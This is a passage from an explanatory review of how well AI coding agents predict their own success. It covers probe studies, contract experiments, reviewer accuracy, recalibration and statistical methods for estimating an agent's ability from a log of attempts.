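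Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Masked by Consensus*, a small self-advantage that such comparisons can hide. They recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it answered, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) on them to predict whether the answer would be right. They also trained probes to predict the same model's success from another model's activations. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted the other's success well.

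Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better predictions. Across four models, the statistically significant gains in AUROC, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma-2-9B on one set of trivia questions, the average rose from about 0.50, which is chance, to 0.53. The gain in the best layer was larger, at 0.08. In mathematics, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

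The difference between subjects makes sense if success at trivia depends on which facts a particular model has stored, while any model can see how difficult a mathematical problem is by reading it. Repairing a bug probably involves both, but the study didn't test coding. Choosing only questions on which the models disagree can also exaggerate the gap, because on those questions, signs that the other model will succeed point to the wrong prediction. Researchers apply a probe from outside, so even if the information is in the activations, the agent may not be able to use it when asked how likely it is to succeed.

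These mixed results suggest that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reaches the same conclusion.

### One response and a rate over many situations

The manager could show the agent a particular conversation and ask whether it will give up its diagnosis there, which is a question about one response to one input. Or she could ask how often it gives up correct diagnoses when users object. That rate covers many inputs, and the agent can't see any of them when it answers.

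Suppose *p*(*x*) is the probability that the agent gives up its diagnosis after reading conversation *x*. If the first word of its reply determines whether it gives up, the agent has to compute *p*(*x*) in a single forward pass on *x* in order to respond. The rate at which it gives up is the average of *p*(*x*) over all such conversations. Reading a description like "users who object to a correct diagnosis" doesn't require the agent to compute *p*(*x*) for any actual conversation, because the description is a different input.

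This suggests the hypothesis that a single forward pass contains enough information to predict one short response, but not enough to determine how often a behaviour occurs across many situations. None of the experiments described above tests this hypothesis directly.

Binder and colleagues' results fit the first half. Their models could predict a letter in a short answer but not the sentiment of a review. The trained models could also predict the probabilities of their answers. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 and "bat" 10, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 per cent of the time. On a task of this kind, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average after it was trained to predict its own answers, compared with 21.3 for a model trained to predict another model's answers. However, these probabilities are rates over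 repeated answers to one prompt, and the model already computes them in order to answer.

The trained habits are evidence against the second half of the hypothesis. Models that could say they preferred risk, or state the weights they gave to different features, must have had some general information about their behaviour without seeing the individual cases. A tendency that is consistent across situations may be easy to store in a form the model can report. The hypothesis is more plausible for rates that vary between kinds of situation, such as when a model gives in often over concurrency bugs but rarely over unit tests.

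An agent could get around the problem by averaging its predictions for many sample conversations, but when Blandfort and Pawar asked models about individual items, those without special training showed almost no self-advantage. Training might help, but for short responses it would be simpler to run the agent on the same conversations and count the results. Inside access would save more effort on long repairs, where each attempt takes a lot of work. But whether a repair succeeds also depends on files the agent hasn't opened and test results it hasn't seen, so a forward pass at the start of the task can't contain that information.

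Researchers could test the hypothesis with probes. They could choose 200 kinds of situation and run an open model on 50 inputs of each kind. They would train one probe to predict the model's response to a single complete input, using the activations after the model reads that input. They would train a second probe to predict how often the model gave that response across the 50 inputs of a kind, using the activations after the model reads only a description of that kind of situation. They would then test both probes on kinds of situation left out of training.

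Researchers would also need to run the same probes on activations from other models, including a close relative, and on the input text alone. The second probe should predict how far the model's rate departs from the cross-model mean, so that difficulty shared across models does not hide any self-knowledge. With fifty inputs, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so researchers would need to compare the results with the noise ceiling.

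The hypothesis predicts that the model's own activations will have an advantage for single responses but not for rates. If they also have an advantage for rates, the hypothesis is wrong, and poor self-reports are at least partly a failure to express information the model has. If they don't, the information could still be there in a form a simple probe can't read. The researchers could then try more complex probes, or finetune the model to report its rates and check whether it is more accurate than a close relative trained on the same data.

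## How well agents predict their own success before, during and after a task

A manager who asks a coding agent how likely it is to fix a bug usually sees only its answer, not its activations. She can then compare such answers with the results. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for factual questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later studies asked models to make similar predictions about coding tasks.

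### Before a coding task

Barkan and colleagues first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task and asked how likely it was to solve it in a single attempt, warning that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate conversation, they had the model write the code. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the model could not solve the task before giving its estimate.

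Despite the warning, every Llama, GPT and Claude model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable models generally weren't less overconfident or better at telling the tasks apart, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each more capable model and discrimination tended to improve.

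### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment offered each model nine coding contracts, one at a time, with a dollar to win or lose on each. The model could still see the earlier offers and its own decisions, code and results, but it learned the outcomes only of contracts it accepted. Barkan and colleagues drew half the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and half from 193 that all had failed. They ran 512 trials, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every one.

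Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as the trial went on. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profits rose. But its mean prediction fell only a little, and its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even at the ninth contract, all the models predicted success more than 50 per cent of the time on average.

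Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The expected profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts, so declining half the contracts at random would earn nothing on average. Sonnet 3.5 must therefore have declined unsolvable tasks more often than solvable ones, using an ability to rank tasks that it already had at the start.

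For example, suppose a model gives solvable tasks an 85 per cent chance of success and unsolvable ones 78 per cent, and accepts anything above 75. It accepts every contract and earns nothing. After some failures, it lowers all its predictions by 5 points, to 80 and 73. It now accepts only the solvable tasks and earns 50 cents per contract on average, although it still ranks the tasks in the same order and its mean prediction is still far too high.

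Barkan and colleagues could explain nearly all of a model's decisions by assuming that it accepted a contract when its stated probability of success was above a cut-off, which could vary with its winnings. They used the cut-offs to estimate how much each model valued money. If *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars, a model at its cut-off *p* is indifferent between accepting and declining, so *p u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*). A model that gives losing a dollar three times as much weight as winning one has a cut-off of 75 per cent, instead of the break-even 50. All the models were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more contracts. Their decisions were reasonable given their predictions, but they overestimated their chances of success.

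Seeing their failures therefore changed the models' willingness to act more than their knowledge of which tasks would fail. Some of the change may also have come from the system prompt, which told the models that failing an accepted contract "indicates that you were overconfident" and that they should be more judicious in future. Barkan and colleagues don't report a version without this hint. An agent that had good reason to start well above 50 per cent isn't necessarily wrong to stay above it after at most eight outcomes, but it is harder to defend GPT-4.1, which barely changed at all.

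The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. Every model had solved all the solvable tasks and failed all the others, so the average result across models on each task would have predicted every outcome correctly. A model could therefore have earned the maximum by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general.

### A scored record in the prompt

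Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tested whether a summary of past successes and failures improves a model's confidence in its answers to new questions. Four models first played a 50-round game, answering questions about common misconceptions and stating their confidence. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99 per cent, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then placed a log of the game before each new question. In it they listed the model's answers, confidence and scores, and stated explicitly whether the model had been overconfident.

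The full method, which also included an instruction to think step by step, cut the average calibration error by 58 per cent. The table shows results for the two parts separately, averaged over four models and three sets of questions.

| Added to the question | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 31.1 | 0.64 |
| Scored log | 62.6% | 27.9 | 0.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 16.6 | 0.69 |
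| Both | 77.4% | 13.0 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which also made the answers more accurate. The log reduced the calibration error by 3 to 4 points with or without reasoning, but on average had little effect on discrimination. Without reasoning, it raised the AUROC for two models and lowered it for the other two. This fits the contract experiment, though here the models answered questions instead of doing agentic work, and stated their confidence with each answer.

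The log probably mattered more than the way the game awarded points. Fang and colleagues compared their scoring rule with a linear one, under which a model that thinks it is more likely right than wrong gets the best expected score by claiming the highest confidence allowed. The linear rule is therefore not strictly proper, although they describe both rules that way. Calibration error was only about one point worse on average under the linear rule. The models may have reacted only to a list of their mistakes, or to the word "overconfident".

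### While the work is under way

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents forecast their own success better as they learn more about a task by reading code and running commands. They gave ten models 499 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. The models estimated their chance of success after each call and after submitting their work. The researchers told them in the prompt that the test was of their estimates, not their success at the task.

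More information often didn't help agents predict their own success. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after their first tool call. The Sonnet models improved at this at first, because they quickly became confident on issues they would go on to fix. They later became worse at it than when they started, as their confidence slowly rose on the other issues too. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

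Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. A fresh instance of the same model made the estimates, rather than the agent doing the work. It could read the code but not run or change anything. The results therefore show how well a model judges work by a copy of itself, and leave out anything the working agent might have known but not written down.

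For the estimates made during a task, the fresh instance saw the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the other agent's steps.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence rose in the previous experiment. The lower averages were mostly closer to the actual success rates, but the doubt was largely uninformative because mean confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's estimates fell more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Real use would also be harder because nobody knows when an agent has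 taken half its steps until it finishes.

Hathidara found that a small agent working in a simulated household began to rank tasks by how likely it was to complete them only after the environment had responded. At the first step, it gave itself exactly a 50 per cent chance of success on all 64 tasks in one check. But forecasts made during a task should be compared with simpler signals, because in recorded runs from three environments, the step number and the length of the agent's output alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. Barkan's and Kaddour's teams mostly avoid this problem by comparing estimates made at the same stage.

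### Before and after seeing the solution

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for an estimate before any work began and another after the agent had produced a patch, the set of changes meant to fix the problem. In a third version, they told the reviewing instance to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the mean estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
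|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had strictly less information. With only 100 tasks, this difference may be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before and from 0.46 to 0.70 after, and Claude's intervals are just as wide. The results show no clear benefit from seeing a finished patch.

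Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

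The overconfidence doesn't come from agents favouring their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91 per cent and its own 72 per cent. Both models may have rated GPT's patches higher because they were better, or at least looked better, while greatly overestimating both sets.

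Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85 per cent chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it reduced confidence without making the reviewer better at telling the two apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more on failures than on successes, but these differences could be due to chance.

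The manager also could not rely on agreement between models. Before the work, all three models' estimates of their chance of success were on the same side of 50 per cent for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

### What recalibration can repair

If the manager has a record of past forecasts and outcomes, she can correct the agent's confidence without changing the agent. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each forecast to log odds, multiplies it by one number and adds another, both chosen to fit the recorded outcomes, and then converts the result back into a probability. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks. If they used the same tasks for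 both, the error on new tasks would probably be larger.

The correction raises or lowers forecasts but keeps them in the same order, as long as the multiplier is positive. Suppose 40 per cent of logged attempts succeeded when the agent forecast 90 per cent, and 30 per cent succeeded when it forecast 70. The manager can replace 90 with 40 and 70 with 30. Her forecasts are now right on average, but the tasks keep the same ranking, so the AUROC is unchanged.

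In money, recalibration is worth about half as much as perfect foresight. Suppose the company offered GPT-5.2-Codex 100 contracts like these tasks, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Accepting them all would lose 30 dollars. If its recalibrated forecasts stayed close to 35 per cent, it would decline them all and lose nothing. With perfect foresight it would accept only the solvable tasks and earn 35 dollars, but recalibration can't help it tell which tasks those are.

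The record alone would have produced better forecasts than the models did. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks, and forecasting a 35 per cent chance of success for every task would give a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, where lower is better. The model's ordinary reviews scored 0.40 and its best method 0.31. Gemini and Claude also did worse than forecasts based on their own success rates, under every method in the study. A manager wouldn't know the exact rate in advance, but a rate from earlier, similar tasks might come close.

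*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence is still useful for ranking, but needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability. A record can also improve the ranking if it contains more than an average, because comparison with particular past cases can separate two tasks that the agent rates equally. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated confidence by retrieving past cases after an agent had finished its work. On AppWorld, a benchmark where failed attempts often show no obvious errors, discrimination between successes and failures averaged 0.86 over four models with this method, compared with 0.72 for the agents' stated confidence. Discrimination also improved as the collection of cases grew.

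### Newer models and outside verdicts

An agent's forecasts can be accurate on average even if they vary little with how long each task takes. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how long they would take to rebuild various programs, and both tended to say about an hour and a half. Opus predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, whereas GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus's average was closer mainly because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. When one of its runs took twice as long as another, its forecast for the longer run was typically only about 18 per cent higher. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also tended to overestimate how long the work would take.

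Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of finished code. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct one the same model had written for the same request. Every reviewer then accepted or rejected all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. Because both implementations in a pair answered the same request, a reviewer couldn't succeed just by recognising hard tasks.

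On average, the reviewers were right 53 per cent of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. The two groups differ mainly in how readily they accept code. No reviewer's acceptance rate for correct code exceeded its rate for wrong code by more than 15 percentage points. Under the terms of the coding contracts, the best reviewer would earn at most 7.5 cents per item, compared with 50 for a perfect reviewer. The study mixes a reviewer's own code with other models' code and asks for verdicts, not probabilities, so it measures general ability to check work.

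An agent's approval of its own repair is weak evidence for a similar reason. If it has misunderstood the request, it is likely to write the wrong code and tests for the same wrong behaviour, so the tests pass. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, agents handled 20 requests in a row on the same software, and their own tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake.

Suppose 35 per cent of an agent's repairs are correct, and the agent approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. That 15-point difference in approval rates is as large as any in the review experiment, but the agent's approval raises the chance that a repair is correct only from 35 to 39 per cent. If the company's tests pass every correct repair and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, passing them raises the chance from 35 to 84 per cent.

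Agents repaired more newly failing tests after a short outside message that verification had failed. Without the message, they repaired 8 to 30 per cent by the next request, depending on the model. After one message, they repaired 28 to 60 per cent. Starting again without the message brought no improvement, so the gain came from the message and not from the extra attempt. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested with repeated messages, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three messages saying only that verification had failed.

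The extra repair round also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of projects in which a previously passing test failed. False alarms did little harm by themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Astra that correct work was wrong, about 98 per cent of the unnecessary repairs left it working. But the agents couldn't tell which alarms were false, so the value of the feedback depended on whoever checked the work.

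## Turning a record of attempts into an estimate of ability

A company that checks its agent's repairs can use the results to forecast whether the next repair will work. To do this, it needs a complete record and a rule for weighing that record against the claims in the agent's description.

### Six steps from a log to a forecast

1. Define the task family, such as concurrency bugs in the company's own code. The company should do this before it looks at any results, since it could otherwise draw the boundary around the successes.
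2. Log every attempt, including abandoned ones, with its configuration: model version, prompt, memory, tools, and limits on time and cost.
3. Obtain an outcome that the agent did not award itself, for example from the company's tests or a human reviewer. Agents judge finished code poorly, so a log of their own verdicts would mostly show how readily they approve.
4. Estimate the success rate from these outcomes and any prior information.
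5. Predict new tasks by writing down a probability for each one before the agent starts.
6. Score the predictions on tasks that played no part in the estimate.

Anyone with the record can calculate the estimate, so the agent doesn't have to. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, an outside analyst interpreted models' histories better than the models did. The agent can load the estimate from a file and use it as its self-model for that kind of task.

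### How many attempts a description is worth

Suppose the description predicts that the agent will repair 70 per cent of concurrency bugs, and the agent then repairs 7 of the first 20. The weight given to the description should depend on how accurate similar descriptions have been. Let *m* be the predicted success rate, and let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of true success rates around similar past predictions.

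A Beta distribution is a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work like counts of successes and failures that someone has already seen. Its mean is *m* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its variance is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*a* + *b* + 1). If we set the variance equal to τ² and solve for the total count, *n*₀ = *a* + *b*, we get:

*n*₀ = *m*(1 − *m*)/τ² − 1

The description therefore counts as *n*₀ attempts with a success rate of *m*. After *s* successes in *n* real attempts, the estimate is (*m* *n*₀ + *s*)/(*n*₀ + *n*). The table shows the results for a description that predicts a 70 per cent success rate.

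| Past scatter (τ) | Attempts the description counts as | Estimate after 7 of 20 | Estimate after 70 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.25 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 83 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

If the agent stands to win or lose a dollar on the next contract, it should decline when τ is 0.20 and accept when τ is 0.05, even though the description and the log are the same in both cases. After 200 attempts, it should decline for any of the three values of τ.

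A description can therefore deserve a great deal of weight, but its wording doesn't show how much. The figure of 83 attempts comes from comparing earlier descriptions with earlier agents' behaviour. In the first example of the coding contract, giving the benchmark score of 60 per cent the weight of ten attempts was an assumption. That weight would be right if true success rates typically differed from such scores by about 15 points. Nobody can estimate τ for a phrase like "expert software engineer", because it doesn't predict a success rate to compare with the results.

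The company can't take τ directly from past measurements, because measured success rates also vary by chance. Suppose τ is 0.05, but the company measured each past agent on only 20 tasks. The measured rates would vary around the rates the descriptions predict with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the company used that figure as τ, it would give the description the weight of 15 attempts instead of 83. It should first subtract the variance due to chance (about 0.0104) from the measured variance (about 0.0129), which leaves 0.0025, the square of 0.05.

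A very small τ also makes some results very unlikely. If true rates stay within about 5 points of a predicted 70 per cent, an agent would repair 7 or fewer of 20 bugs less than 1 per cent of the time. The company should check whether this agent and these bugs resemble the past cases before it settles on an estimate of 0.63.

### Correcting a known bias first

The calculation assumes that past predictions were right on average, but Barkan and colleagues found that agents' own predictions are usually too high. The company should correct for this overestimation before deciding how much weight to give a prediction.

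Suppose agents that predicted 70 per cent have achieved 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The corrected prediction is 50 per cent, so *m* = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, and it counts as 24 attempts. After 7 successes in 20, the estimate is 0.43. If the company instead treated the whole error as scatter around 70 per cent, τ would be 0.22 and the prediction would count as only about 3 attempts, which would ignore most of the information in a forecast that is consistently too high but otherwise fairly accurate.

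Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 per cent, whereas subtracting 20 points would make a forecast of 10 per cent negative. Lowering a forecast from 70 to 50 per cent multiplies its odds by 3/7, and the same factor lowers a forecast of 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. The company should check against its record whether one factor suits both high and low forecasts.

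### A curve for harder tasks

A single rate treats every concurrency bug as equally hard. If the company can measure difficulty, it can fit a curve, as METR does to estimate time horizons. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve is a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of human completion time.

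Suppose an agent's curve gives it a 50 per cent chance at tasks that take people 2 hours and an 80 per cent chance at tasks that take 30 minutes. Those are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so a task a quarter as long has four times the odds. On this kind of curve, the same factor applies at every length, so an 8-hour task, which is four times as long as a 2-hour one, has odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. In general, if *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *t* is the task length, the odds are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Here *k* is 1, so a 4-hour task has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance.

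The curve lets attempts at short tasks inform forecasts for long ones. But if the agent has never tried anything longer than 2 hours, the 20 per cent forecast depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve can't be fitted separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve may become flatter, and the estimated 80 per cent horizon may fall even though the model is no worse at easy tasks.

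The time a task takes a human also has to predict the agent's success in the domain where the agent works. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. METR also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software work, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs.

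Another approach is to estimate difficulty from the results of many agents. Test designers use item response theory for this. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*. The agent's probability of success is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)), so it has an even chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

Researchers fitted this model to results on 250 tasks in *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive computer security, where every agent tried each task four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chances of success for three tiers of agents were 77, 61 and 42 per cent. The formula implies that on a task where the top tier has a 50 per cent chance of success, the bottom tier has about an 18 per cent chance. Even the strongest agent had a predicted chance below 50 per cent on 66 tasks. Knowing which 66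 would help someone choose work for that agent more than knowing its average score would.

### When the agent has made few attempts

After 7 successes in 20 attempts, the measured rate is 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 21 points either way. The margin is roughly twice the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of attempts. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many attempts. For a rate near 50 per cent, a margin of 20 points takes about 24 attempts, 10 points about 96, and 5 points about 384.

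These figures assume that each attempt is at a different task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50 per cent success rate on the mixed third, one attempt at each of 100 such tasks gives a standard error of 5 points. Ten attempts at each of 10 tasks gives a standard error of 13 points, about the same as one attempt at each of 14 tasks. Repeating a task shows how reliably the agent does that task, but it adds little to an estimate for the whole family.

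The company can pool results across task families when it has few attempts in one of them. It can use the same formula as for a description, with the agent's average across families as *m* and the standard deviation of its true rates across families as τ. If the average is 60 per cent and the standard deviation is 20 points, the average counts as 5 attempts.

| Record in one family | Measured rate | Pooled estimate |
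|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 43% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 33% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 22% |

Pooling keeps the company from giving up on a kind of work after two failures, but it also makes the company slower to notice a family where the agent is unusually bad. The less the families differ, the more the company should pool. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 20, the average would count as 95 attempts.

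Results from other agents can also help estimate a new agent's ability. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its model and another for its scaffold. The method can then predict the ability of a new combination of model and scaffold if other agents have used each of them separately. On two coding benchmarks, predictions for new combinations had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for a forecast based only on how often other agents solved each task.

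Ge and colleagues tested the accuracy of this starting estimate for 30 such combinations on SWE-bench Verified. Before the new agent had tried any tasks, its estimated ability was off by an average of 0.79 in log odds, enough to turn an even chance of success into a forecast of 69 per cent. An estimate that started with almost no prior information needed about 10 randomly chosen tasks to become as accurate. After about 40 tasks, the starting point hardly mattered.

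A description giving only the names of the agent's model and scaffold was about as informative here as ten attempts, but only because the results of other agents with the same parts had been measured.

### Predicting new tasks from what they demand

Length and difficulty each describe a task with one number, but an agent may fail a short task because it lacks one particular skill the task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual a question is. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each demand, from 0 to 5 or above. Its ratings correlated with a human consensus at 0.86 on average.

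They then tested 15 language models and built a capability profile for each from its results on individual questions. For each demand, they plotted the model's success rate against the demand level, leaving out questions that were harder in some other respect. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as with a 50 per cent time horizon. If a question needs level 4 of a skill and the model's ability is 2, the profile predicts failure and gives a reason for it.

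To make numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model on that model's successes and failures, with the demand ratings as input. They compared these predictors with others that used the text of the question. The table shows the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the forecast | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
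|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a finetuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A description would usually quote the average accuracy, which can't distinguish one question from another. The demand ratings had no advantage over the finetuned model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on unfamiliar ones, with their calibration error rising only from 0.01 to 0.04. The forecasts got worse mainly for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

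Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the *Nature* version of this work, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version, the AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87. The 88 per cent may therefore measure discrimination, meaning how well the predictions separate successes from failures, rather than the share of predictions that were right.

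These tests used questions that models answer in text, which involve little of the interaction that agents need. Ge and colleagues predicted success on four agentic coding benchmarks from task features such as the problem statement, code, tests and correct solution. Their predictors had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 on new tasks from benchmarks seen in training, and 0.67 to 0.74 on two benchmarks left out of training.

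An agent deciding whether to accept a contract wouldn't have the correct solution. Predictions made from the problem statement alone had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 on new tasks. On GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster, they were no better than predicting that each agent would succeed at its average rate.

That comparison also shows that pooling attempts from different agents can inflate the AUROC. For a single agent, a forecast from its average success rate has an AUROC of 0.50. In Ge and colleagues' tests, such forecasts scored 0.66 to 0.73 because the tests pooled attempts from strong and weak agents, and a strong agent is more likely to succeed whatever the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, demonstrated this effect on 17 agentic benchmarks. Even when they assigned the same difficulty to all 5,230 tasks, the pooled AUROC was 0.715.

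They therefore tested whether predicted difficulties ranked the tasks within each benchmark correctly. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.40 when similar tasks were in the training data, and 0.23 on a benchmark that was not in the training data. Both correlations are modest, but higher than the roughly 0.1 from predicting difficulty by the length of the task description. The method also uses far fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, than running agents on the tasks. In their example, rating 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while running agents ten times on each task takes about 100 million.

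A profile also needs a rule for tasks that require several abilities at once. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) inferred profiles for six AI systems from their successes and failures on a battery of 19,535 questions. For each skill, they subtracted the question's demand from the system's ability, and then they combined the differences. The result is the average difference if strengths compensate for weaknesses, or the lowest difference if the weakest skill is a bottleneck. Suppose an agent exceeds a bug's demand for programming by 2 units of log odds but falls short on reasoning about timing by 2. Averaging gives it a 50 per cent chance of success, and the bottleneck rule gives it 12 per cent. Prunty and colleagues used a formula that can move gradually between the two rules.

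Their profiles contain a range for each ability instead of a single score, and the range is wider where the record has little evidence. A range can stay wide even with a large record if the tasks that need one skill always need another too, because a failure could come from either. Prunty and colleagues merged 16 rated skills into eight groups for this reason. A company could learn more from a few added tasks that need only one of the two skills than from hundreds that need both.

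Whichever method the company uses, it should compare the forecasts with two simpler ones, one based only on the description and the other only on the agent's average success rate so far. If a detailed profile doesn't predict results on new tasks better than the average does, the company has no reason to use it to decide which contracts to accept. The comparison with the description also gives the company another past case for improving its estimate of τ for the next agent.

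### Dispositions as rates over situations

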